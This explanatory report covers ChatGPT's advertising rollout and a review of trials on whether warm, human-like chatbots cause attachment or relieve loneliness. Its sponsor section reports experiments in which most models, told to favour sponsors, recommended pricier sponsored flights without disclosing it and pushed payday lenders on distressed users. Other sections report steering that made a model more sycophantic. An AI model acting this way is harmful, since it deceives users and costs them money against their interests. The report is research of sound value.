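- Advertising supports the company's mission of making AI accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and users can always tell them apart.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
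- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

It also said that during the test it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who its software predicted were under 18, and would not show ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

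The test began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. Ads appeared in a labelled box below the answer. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads, so someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. In March it reported, without giving figures, that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

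As its advertising business grew, OpenAI changed how it chooses which ads to show. At launch, it said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. It now runs an auction that takes account of both relevance and price. In the usual form of such an auction, the company running it multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. If one shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, it scores 2.0. A second shop that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4, so it wins and pays $2.50, since 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0. This design limits how far a rich advertiser can buy its way into an unrelated conversation, although a higher bid now improves its chances.

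In August OpenAI began to accept some health and finance advertisers. By then it had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Display ads followed in October, according to *OpenAI Is Testing More Ads In ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026). While ChatGPT generates an image, the user may see several pictures from one advertiser, which disappear when the image is ready. These ads fill time the user already spends waiting, so the format does not in itself require a longer conversation.

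### Which promises have held

OpenAI has kept its paid plans above Go free of ads, and it still offers a free version without them. Free users who refuse ads get fewer messages and now also lose tools such as image generation. The launch announcement mentioned only the reduction in messages.

The promise about sensitive topics still holds, but it is narrower. Some health companies can now advertise, but not beside a conversation about the user's own health. The wording has changed from "health" in January to "personal health" in the current rules, which could allow an ad next to a general question about vitamins. Political advertising remains banned.

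OpenAI still withholds ads from accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. Its software estimates age from signals such as how old the account is, when the person uses it and what they discuss, and the estimate will sometimes be wrong. The original test was limited to logged-in users, but ads now also appear to people who are not logged in. A child who opens ChatGPT without an account may therefore see ads, and OpenAI has no account history from which to estimate the child's age. OpenAI says that these ads are suitable for all audiences. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

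It is harder to check whether answers are independent of ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) defines commercial influence as the change that a commercial intervention makes to the probability that the system recommends a product to a given user in a given situation. If ChatGPT would recommend a certain tent to 10% of campers without advertising and recommends it to 14% once the maker advertises, the influence is four percentage points. An outsider can't calculate this difference, because they can observe only how often ChatGPT recommends the tent now.

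The available figures on whether ads influence chatbots' answers are reassuring but limited. In a study reported by Search Engine Land, the answer above an ad mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.44% of the time, and only 3.63% of advertisers also appeared among the answer's sources. Even if the ads caused all of those mentions, the effect would be small. But counting mentions would miss subtler influence, such as an answer that makes a whole category of product sound more necessary than it is.

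Nobody outside OpenAI can check its promise about time spent. A column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) said OpenAI had a decent chance of keeping its promises on banner-style ads and personal data in the short term, but that the one about time spent would be harder to keep. That promise is also narrow, because OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as it explained in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Click-based ads reward frequent visits, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still have a financial reason to make ChatGPT habit-forming.

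Some critics do not trust the principles. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, offers a cynical reading in which OpenAI will increase usage, make money from it, and call the result "access". In an essay republished by DT Next, a researcher who quit OpenAI writes that users have told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and that ads built on this archive could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. OpenAI's rule against ads near sensitive chats addresses only part of this concern, because a user's past chats can help determine which ad appears beside a harmless chat. OpenAI says that advertisers receive no sensitive information, but the concern is about how OpenAI itself uses that information.

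### Meta and Anthropic

Meta has taken a different approach. According to Qiu and Mei, it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see across its platforms, and as of May 2026 it had not disclosed any paid placements inside the chats. Someone who tells Meta AI about a planned hiking trip might later see ads for boots on Instagram. A conversation can therefore be valuable to Meta for what it reveals about the user, even if the user never sees an ad while chatting.

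This gives Meta a more direct reason than OpenAI has to want a chatbot that people confide in. People generally tell a friend more than they tell a search engine, so human-like behaviour that draws out personal details could improve Meta's ads. Advertising makes up about 98% of Meta's revenue, according to the column in Advisor Perspectives. Meta has also given the most detailed account of any company of how it tunes companion chatbots for engagement. But nothing published links that tuning to advertising, and the published measures for it did not include advertising income or how much users disclosed.

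Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside the conversation, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that the user did not ask for. This removes one conflict of interest. Anthropic also has little to gain from idle chatter on a flat subscription, because it pays for the computing. But it still needs people to renew, so it too can be tempted to give them what they like at the expense of what helps them.

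### Who sees ChatGPT's ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed outside study of ChatGPT's ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August 2026. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa wrote about the ads again in October for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank (*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026).

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which researchers created 91 simulated accounts and used neighbourhood data to give them different incomes and racial backgrounds. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and retail and information companies placed about 57% of them.

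Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the richer account's odds are little more than a third of the poorer one's. Because the published ratio is rounded, the true multiplier over that range could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.47. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

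The researchers could not tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted cheaper neighbourhoods, or the simulated people may have talked about different things. Either way, the gap is probably larger among real users than simulated ones, because people with more money can more easily pay for a plan without ads. If advertising comes to reward compulsive use, it will do so first among people who can't afford to leave the free version.

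### What happens when a company asks a model to favour a sponsor

ChatGPT's ads appear outside its answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how language models behave when a company instead puts its commercial preferences in the hidden instructions. They set up a booking assistant for a website sponsored by three airlines, with instructions that encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model could offer a sponsored one or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, level of reasoning and type of user, and chose the sponsors at random so that an airline's reputation would not affect the results.

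Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users in 64% of trials and to poorer users in 49%.

In another version, the user had already chosen an airline and only wanted to book. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten, usually without mentioning the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these four models to recommend the expensive flight, but it still failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the cases counted.

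*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with two older OpenAI models and ten openly available models. These ten recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average. That figure depends on which program classifies the replies. Two other classifiers gave 65% and 71% for the same texts, but the behaviour was common by all three measures.

Maier and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the website's commission for one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by 78 points or more. The model's recommendations apparently depended on whether the user could afford the more expensive ticket, rather than on how much the company stood to gain.

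The researchers then tried four short additions to the user's message:

| What the user adds | Sponsored recommendations, average of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| A request to act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| A request to disregard instructions that favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| A request for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| A request for a neutral comparison table, then the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% |

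Maier and colleagues credit the table with the best result and recommend teaching people to ask for one. But in the same prompt they also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked nearly as well. The experiment does not show that a table would protect someone choosing a mattress or a therapist who could not decide on price alone. Asking for a table also helps only people who already suspect a problem.

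The most worrying result came when the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, and had a user describe financial distress. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that could not tell a recommendation from a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that few were warnings. Wu and colleagues found a rate of 71% for the newer GPT-5.1.

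OpenAI runs ChatGPT's ads on a separate system, so these findings don't describe how the ads work today. The experiments show what could happen if a company abandoned that separation. Most of the tested models would have followed a mild request to put the sponsor first, so users' protection depends mainly on company policy. Neither study tested a companion app with a similar arrangement, which would be a harsher test because its users may be lonely and may think of the recommendation as coming from a friend.

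### Whether people notice ads inside an answer

People often do not notice ads in a chatbot's replies. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a later study of how people judge such ads, many of the 179 participants failed to recognise the ads, and they sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed advertising. Qiu and Mei also cite evidence that people can find replies with embedded ads at least as helpful as those without.

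A company that relied on user ratings would therefore get little warning. The ratings might even be higher for hidden ads than for labelled ones. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked about carried an advertising label, because the AI seemed less neutral. A company that discloses its ads may therefore lose users' trust, at least in the short run, while one that hides them keeps that trust until someone finds out.

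### Would limiting ads help users?

Advertising pays for the service that free users receive, so the obvious remedy of restricting it involves a trade-off. Ji and colleagues built an economic model of this trade-off in October 2026. In the model, one company offers several plans and chooses each one's quality, price and amount of advertising, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). Users value quality differently and choose the plan that suits them best.

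Advertising makes the service worse, because it may bias answers or discourage people from sharing information the assistant needs. If the company supplies quality q and an amount of advertising a, the user experiences quality q(1 − δa), where δ is the share of quality lost at maximum advertising. But advertising also gives the company a reason to supply quality, since a better assistant can match ads to users more accurately. Each extra unit of quality brings in λa of advertising income, where λ measures how strongly ad income depends on quality.

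The trade-off is easiest to see for a user on the borderline of being worth serving. Without ads, the company would give this user nothing useful, because the discounts needed to stop richer customers from switching to a better cheap plan would cancel out any subscription income from it. With ads, the company improves the service until another unit of quality costs as much as it earns. In the model, another unit costs q and earns λa, so the company stops at q = λa, and the user experiences a quality of λa(1 − δa).

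If λ = 0.3 and δ = 0.8, values chosen only for illustration, the user experiences a quality of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 under maximum advertising. A cap of 0.6 lowers the quality supplied from 0.3 to 0.18, but ads spoil a smaller share of it, so the experienced quality rises to about 0.09. A complete ban reduces experienced quality to zero. If ads do less damage, with δ below 0.5, any cap makes this user worse off.

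Ji and colleagues found that a moderate cap on advertising can be better for consumers as a whole than either a ban or no limit. They also found that advertising can hurt subscribers to the best plan, even though they never see an ad. Ads make the middle plans a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge more for the best plan without improving it.

The model leaves out competition between companies. More seriously for the dispute about engagement, it also leaves out any way for the company to make users stay longer than they want to, and advertising in the model only makes the service less valuable to them. The model therefore supports the argument that a total ban could deprive poorer users of a useful service, but it cannot be used to judge whether a cap would reduce dependence. For children, the case for a ban also rests on their vulnerability to persuasion, which the model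 does not include.

### Have ads made chatbots more engaging or more human-like?

There is no direct evidence that selling advertising has made chatbots warmer, more talkative or harder to leave. The audit by Lurie and colleagues measured who received ads and what the ads promoted. The flight experiments measured recommendations, and Tang and colleagues studied whether people noticed ads. None of these studies compared a chatbot's behavior before and after its owner began selling ads.

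The timing also counts against advertising as the main cause so far. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, more than nine months before the first ad appeared in ChatGPT. In 2022, Chai was already selecting replies to keep users writing. Both companies had other reasons to want people to return, including subscriptions and competition for users. Plans for future advertising may have influenced some decisions before the ads launched, but establishing that would require internal documents.

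Some advertising is becoming more conversational, which is different from making the assistant more like a friend. Qiu and Mei report that Microsoft's Copilot introduces an ad with what the company calls an "ad voice", a passage explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. OpenAI lets users message some advertisers through their ads.

OpenAI could measure the effect of ads fairly easily. It introduced them in different countries at different times, so it could check whether ChatGPT's behaviour or its users' habits changed first in the United States and only later in Britain and Japan. Outside researchers could send identical messages to the free and paid versions every month and look for a growing difference in flattery or attempts to prolong the chat. The two versions may run on different models, so a difference alone would not prove that ads were the cause, but a gap that opened soon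 after ads arrived in each country would be hard to explain in any other way.

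## Randomised trials with adults: does human-likeness cause attachment and harm?

Critics say human-like chatbots make people attached to them and leave them worse off. Randomised trials test this better than surveys, because lonely people may both prefer a friendly chatbot and use it more. The trials published so far suggest that a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour causes some attachment within a month. They have not shown that it makes adults lonelier or more depressed on average, but participants used the chatbots only a little.

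### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The largest trial comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship while changing as little else as possible. Written instructions were too unreliable because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon them. When simulated users asked chatbots with written instructions to change their manner halfway through, for example to act more like a tool, the chatbots shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

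Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model represents the conversation so far as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to make a certain behaviour more likely. The team trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies had features such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made these replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more probable.

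A multiplier, written λ, sets the dose:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose three of the activations are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.0, and the matching numbers in the vector are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. At λ = 0.5, half of each vector number is added to its activation, so the model continues with 0.4, −0.45 and 0.9. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is most relationship-seeking at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. Simulated users could barely change the model's manner.

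Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each of them a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 91% of those who had a first conversation finished the trial. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

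The main results compare the two warm versions with the two deliberately cold ones and leave out the unsteered model. The difference in effect between a warm chatbot and an ordinary assistant is probably smaller.

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
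| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

Steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore come from flattery.

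### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but a gambler may still feel driven to play after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found each conversation. They measured wanting mainly by how strongly participants agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

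In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, a fall of 62% before rounding. About half of that fall came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings dropped by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. The rest came from people getting used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly four points over the month.

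This matters for companies that test new versions briefly, as Meta did in its seven-day A/B tests. At the trial's average rate of change, the advantage would still have been between nine and ten points after five sessions. A company that stopped testing then would have estimated the lasting appeal of warmth at more than twice its actual level.

Over the trial, participants came to want the chatbot more even as they liked it less. Their sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In earlier weeks, they knew it would be back on Monday. The rise may therefore be due more to the approaching end of the trial than to steadily growing attachment. This timing does not explain the difference between warm and cold versions, since everyone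 lost access at the same point.

Growing attachment is not a bad sign in itself, since the bond also deepens in a good marriage as excitement fades. But Kirk and colleagues found that participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, and that the decline was faster with the warmer versions.

The team also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or give up some time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose the goodbye. They had reported much more sadness than those who left at once, 65.6 points against 35.9. However, goodbye rates did not differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. The link with sadness supports the questionnaire as a measure of attachment, but the goodbyes are weaker evidence that warmth causes attachment.

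Engagingness, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Because of this peak, a rule that forbade only the most effusive behaviour could push a product towards the level at which people become most attached.

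### Number needed to harm

Averages can hide people who react unusually, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose in 45% of participants, both fell in 18%, and liking rose while wanting fell in 14%. In the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a sign of developing dependency.

To express how much warmth added to this risk, they used the "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

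number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The published odds ratio implies that about 25.0% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, against 20.7% with a cold one. That difference of 4.3 percentage points means one more person shows the pattern for about every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The figure for discussing emotions instead of politics is also 23. Roughly 27% of people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations showed the pattern, compared with 18% of those who had neither, which is one more person for about every 11.

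"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. Someone whose sadness rating rose slightly while their enjoyment fell slightly was counted in this group, even if they slept well, saw their friends and never thought about the chatbot after the trial. About a fifth of the people with a cold chatbot also showed the pattern. Dividing a product's user numbers by 23 would therefore not show how many people it had made dependent. The figures are better evidence that warmth and emotional topics shift people towards dependency than of how many become dependent.

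### Well-being and beliefs about AI

Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.) Social health differed by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Because the trial was large, these results make a sizeable average effect, good or bad, unlikely at this amount of use.

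People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the emotional group would be worse off than a random person from the politics group about 52% of the time. It is unclear whether the emotional conversations did any harm, because people who had them were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful. However, participants were not randomly assigned to have one session or a month of them, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

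The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones did. This advantage also shrank over the month.

Using a warm chatbot for a month led people to rate AI assistants in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and about five points higher on whether they really are conscious and can have feelings. Most participants still thought that AI is not truly conscious. Kirk and colleagues found that a single session had no lasting effect on the belief that AI really is conscious, so changing that belief seems to take repeated contact. This bears on the argument that labelling is enough to prevent deception, because every participant knew they were talking to an AI and its manner still influenced their beliefs about AI.

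People noticed the chatbot's memory, but it had almost no effect on liking or well-being. This is surprising, because critics often list memory among the features that make users attached to companion chatbots. Four weeks of short conversations may be too little for a shared history to build up.

### Are chatbots becoming more relationship-seeking?

To see where existing products fall on this scale, Kirk and colleagues sent 100 test messages to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median model of 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, just over half the 0.5 at which attachment peaked in the trial.

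The trend is steep, but a single program did the scoring, and the team wrote the test messages to bring out differences in relationship-seeking. The trend covers models as developers supply them, without the hidden instructions that turn a model into a particular product. It also does not show why scores rose. Kirk and colleagues suspect that developers train models on people's preferences in single conversations, which is when warmth is most appealing. Models released in 2026 may have continued the trend or reversed it.

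### Text and voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial

A voice is one of the most obvious ways to make a chatbot seem human. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested its effects in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. They asked American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study used the GPT-4o model, before the April 2025 update that made it more flattering. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

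Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study and met its rules on daily use. If the people who dropped out of the voice groups differed from those who dropped out of the text groups, the comparison is no longer fully random.

People spent clearly longer with the chatbot when they used voice: 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral voice, compared with 4.4 with text. This may simply be because speaking takes longer than typing and reading. The researchers also had to estimate the time for text from the messages.

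The main results are easy to misread because the paper labels all its coefficients β, although their units differ. For voice against text, a coefficient is the difference in points on the questionnaire's own scale. For daily use, it is the difference in points associated with one standard deviation more use, not one more minute.

| Outcome and its scale | Engaging voice instead of text | One standard deviation more daily use |
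|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.034 | +0.034 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | +0.030 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.114 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.041 | +0.040 |

All of these are small. The loneliness score is the average of eight questions, so a difference of 0.034 is about a quarter of one step on one question.

The middle column compares randomly assigned groups, and it contradicts the simple view that a more human-like chatbot makes people more dependent. Fang and colleagues report most of these differences as significant, but their table is inconsistent. It lists 981 observations, yet its degrees of freedom and standard errors fit 4,905 records, or five per person. If the analysis counted everyone five times, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2. After correcting for this, the engaging voice's effect on dependence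 would still be significant and its effect on problematic use would be borderline, but the other differences between voice and text would not be significant. In the paper's other analysis, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, none of the differences between voice and text is significant.

The voice results also compare people who spent equally long with ChatGPT, although voice appears to have lengthened use. If longer use is harmful, this comparison misses the harm voice causes by lengthening it. Text replies were also empathetic more often than voice replies. An automated count put the share at 47% for text, 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. The trial therefore compared different mixtures of human-like features, and it is best read as finding no convincing evidence of harm from voice.

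The topic of conversation made little difference either. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything, and the other analysis again shows no significant difference.

The trial's best-known finding, that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, comes from the right-hand column of the table. These links would probably survive a correction for the repeated records. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the trial cannot show whether heavy use caused these outcomes. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who lost a partner in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier.

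Over the four weeks, the participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Both measures fell by 0.02 points per week, or about 0.08 over the trial. Since no group went without a chatbot, these changes may have come from holidays or the time of year. The trial only compares versions of ChatGPT with one another, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

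A smaller experiment also suggests that human-like features can have opposite effects. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Those who designed a picture for it felt more rapport. When the chatbot quietly imitated the user's writing style, as people do with friends, users were less satisfied and even thought it adapted to them less. Brandt and Wang suggest that the shifting style made it seem inconsistent.

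### Replika compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

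With fewer than 80 people in each group, a study like this can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its results make a large effect of Replika unlikely but provide little evidence for or against a modest one.

After one and two weeks, the Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this wish as a desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging, but the questions did not specify whose company participants wanted.

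The participants who wanted company most at the start saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, usually good ones. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that companion chatbots influence people's social lives through anthropomorphism. This is plausible, but participants were randomly assigned only to use Replika, not to see it as human. People who enjoyed it may have rated both its humanity and its effects on their relationships generously. Seeing Replika as human made no difference to answers on the separate questionnaire about social health.

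Loneliness at the start did not predict anthropomorphism. This counts against the theory that people who lack company see machines as more human, unless wanting company matters more than lacking it.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued. Of those who answered, 62% had kept playing the word games for at least a while, but only 22% had kept using Replika. This counts against the idea that companions hook anyone who tries them. It is less informative about people who download Replika because they want a companion, since these participants used it at a researcher's request.

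They also describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people. Participants encouraged to talk to a chatbot about their feelings became more attached to it but not more dependent on it, and they grew fonder of spending time with other people.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of companions. The researchers took up the question after Replika's chief executive and investors told them that the app made its users less lonely. In the main experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to another person online, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to Jessie but were told it was human.

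| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot that they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and more than people had expected. The groups analysed were small, with between 32 and 58 people in each. Of 601 recruits, 305 were excluded because they failed a comprehension check, mostly due to a confusing question. De Freitas and colleagues report that the results hold when they include them.

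In a further study, participants used a companion chatbot for a week, and their loneliness fell consistently. Another study compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very limited chatbot. Feeling heard explained more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did. If so, removing the human-like manner that critics object to would also remove some of the comfort people get from these chatbots.

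A trial published in 2026 casts doubt on whether the relief lasts. Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, is an early version of the paper. Li and colleagues divided 296 first-term university students into three groups. For two weeks, one group texted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, another texted with a fellow student they didn't know, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The University of British Columbia (UBC) announced the journal article in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), which reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved people's mood but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

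The chatbot expressed more understanding and care than the human partners did, but students were less likely to respond in kind. Li suggests that people also need to give support, because doing so makes them feel that they matter. The psychologist Nicholas Epley similarly told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. These explanations are compatible with De Freitas and colleagues' finding, since feeling heard may improve someone's evening without making them less lonely over a month.

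The comparison may have favoured the humans. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the students paired with each other met briefly face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. New students also have a reason to befriend a classmate. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

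Another trial had a more favourable result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students either to use Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot, for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among those with the app. The app had no significant effect on depression or anxiety. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and holds shares in it. Because the waiting-list group had no alternative activity, the benefit could have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. Cachia and colleagues think the app reduced loneliness partly by suggesting ways to contact other people, such as complimenting someone.

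### Why the results differ

| Trial | Amount of use | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, main experiment | 15 minutes, once | A person, YouTube, doing nothing | Fell about as much as with a person |
| Li | Daily texting for two weeks | A fellow student, a journal | No better than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for three weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
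| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | A colder version | No significant difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | About 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Tiny differences that depend on the analysis |
| Cachia and colleagues | 5 to 20 minutes a week for six weeks | A waiting list | Fell slightly faster with the app |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after using the chatbot and rose by 4.9 after sitting alone with nothing to do, a difference of nearly 12 points. The chatbot's advantage was under four points over YouTube and about zero over another person. Defenders and critics of companion chatbots can therefore both cite the experiment accurately. The fair comparison is with whatever the user would otherwise have done,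 which might be phoning a friend or doing nothing.

The trials also differ in how they measured loneliness. Asking people how lonely they feel a minute after a friendly chat captures a passing state, while the longer questionnaires cover companionship and being left out in life generally. The findings are more consistent than the trials' headlines suggest. Kirk and colleagues, Li and colleagues and De Freitas and colleagues all found that a warm or supportive chatbot makes people feel better for a while. In the trials that lasted two weeks or more, the only clear reduction in loneliness relative to a group without a chatbot came with an app that urged its users to see people.

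All the doses were low, so differences in dose and duration explain less than one might expect. PsyPost reports that Li's students exchanged only eight to ten messages a day with the chatbot. Duration matters more for attachment, since Kirk and colleagues found effects on people's interest in future AI companionship after a month but not after one session.

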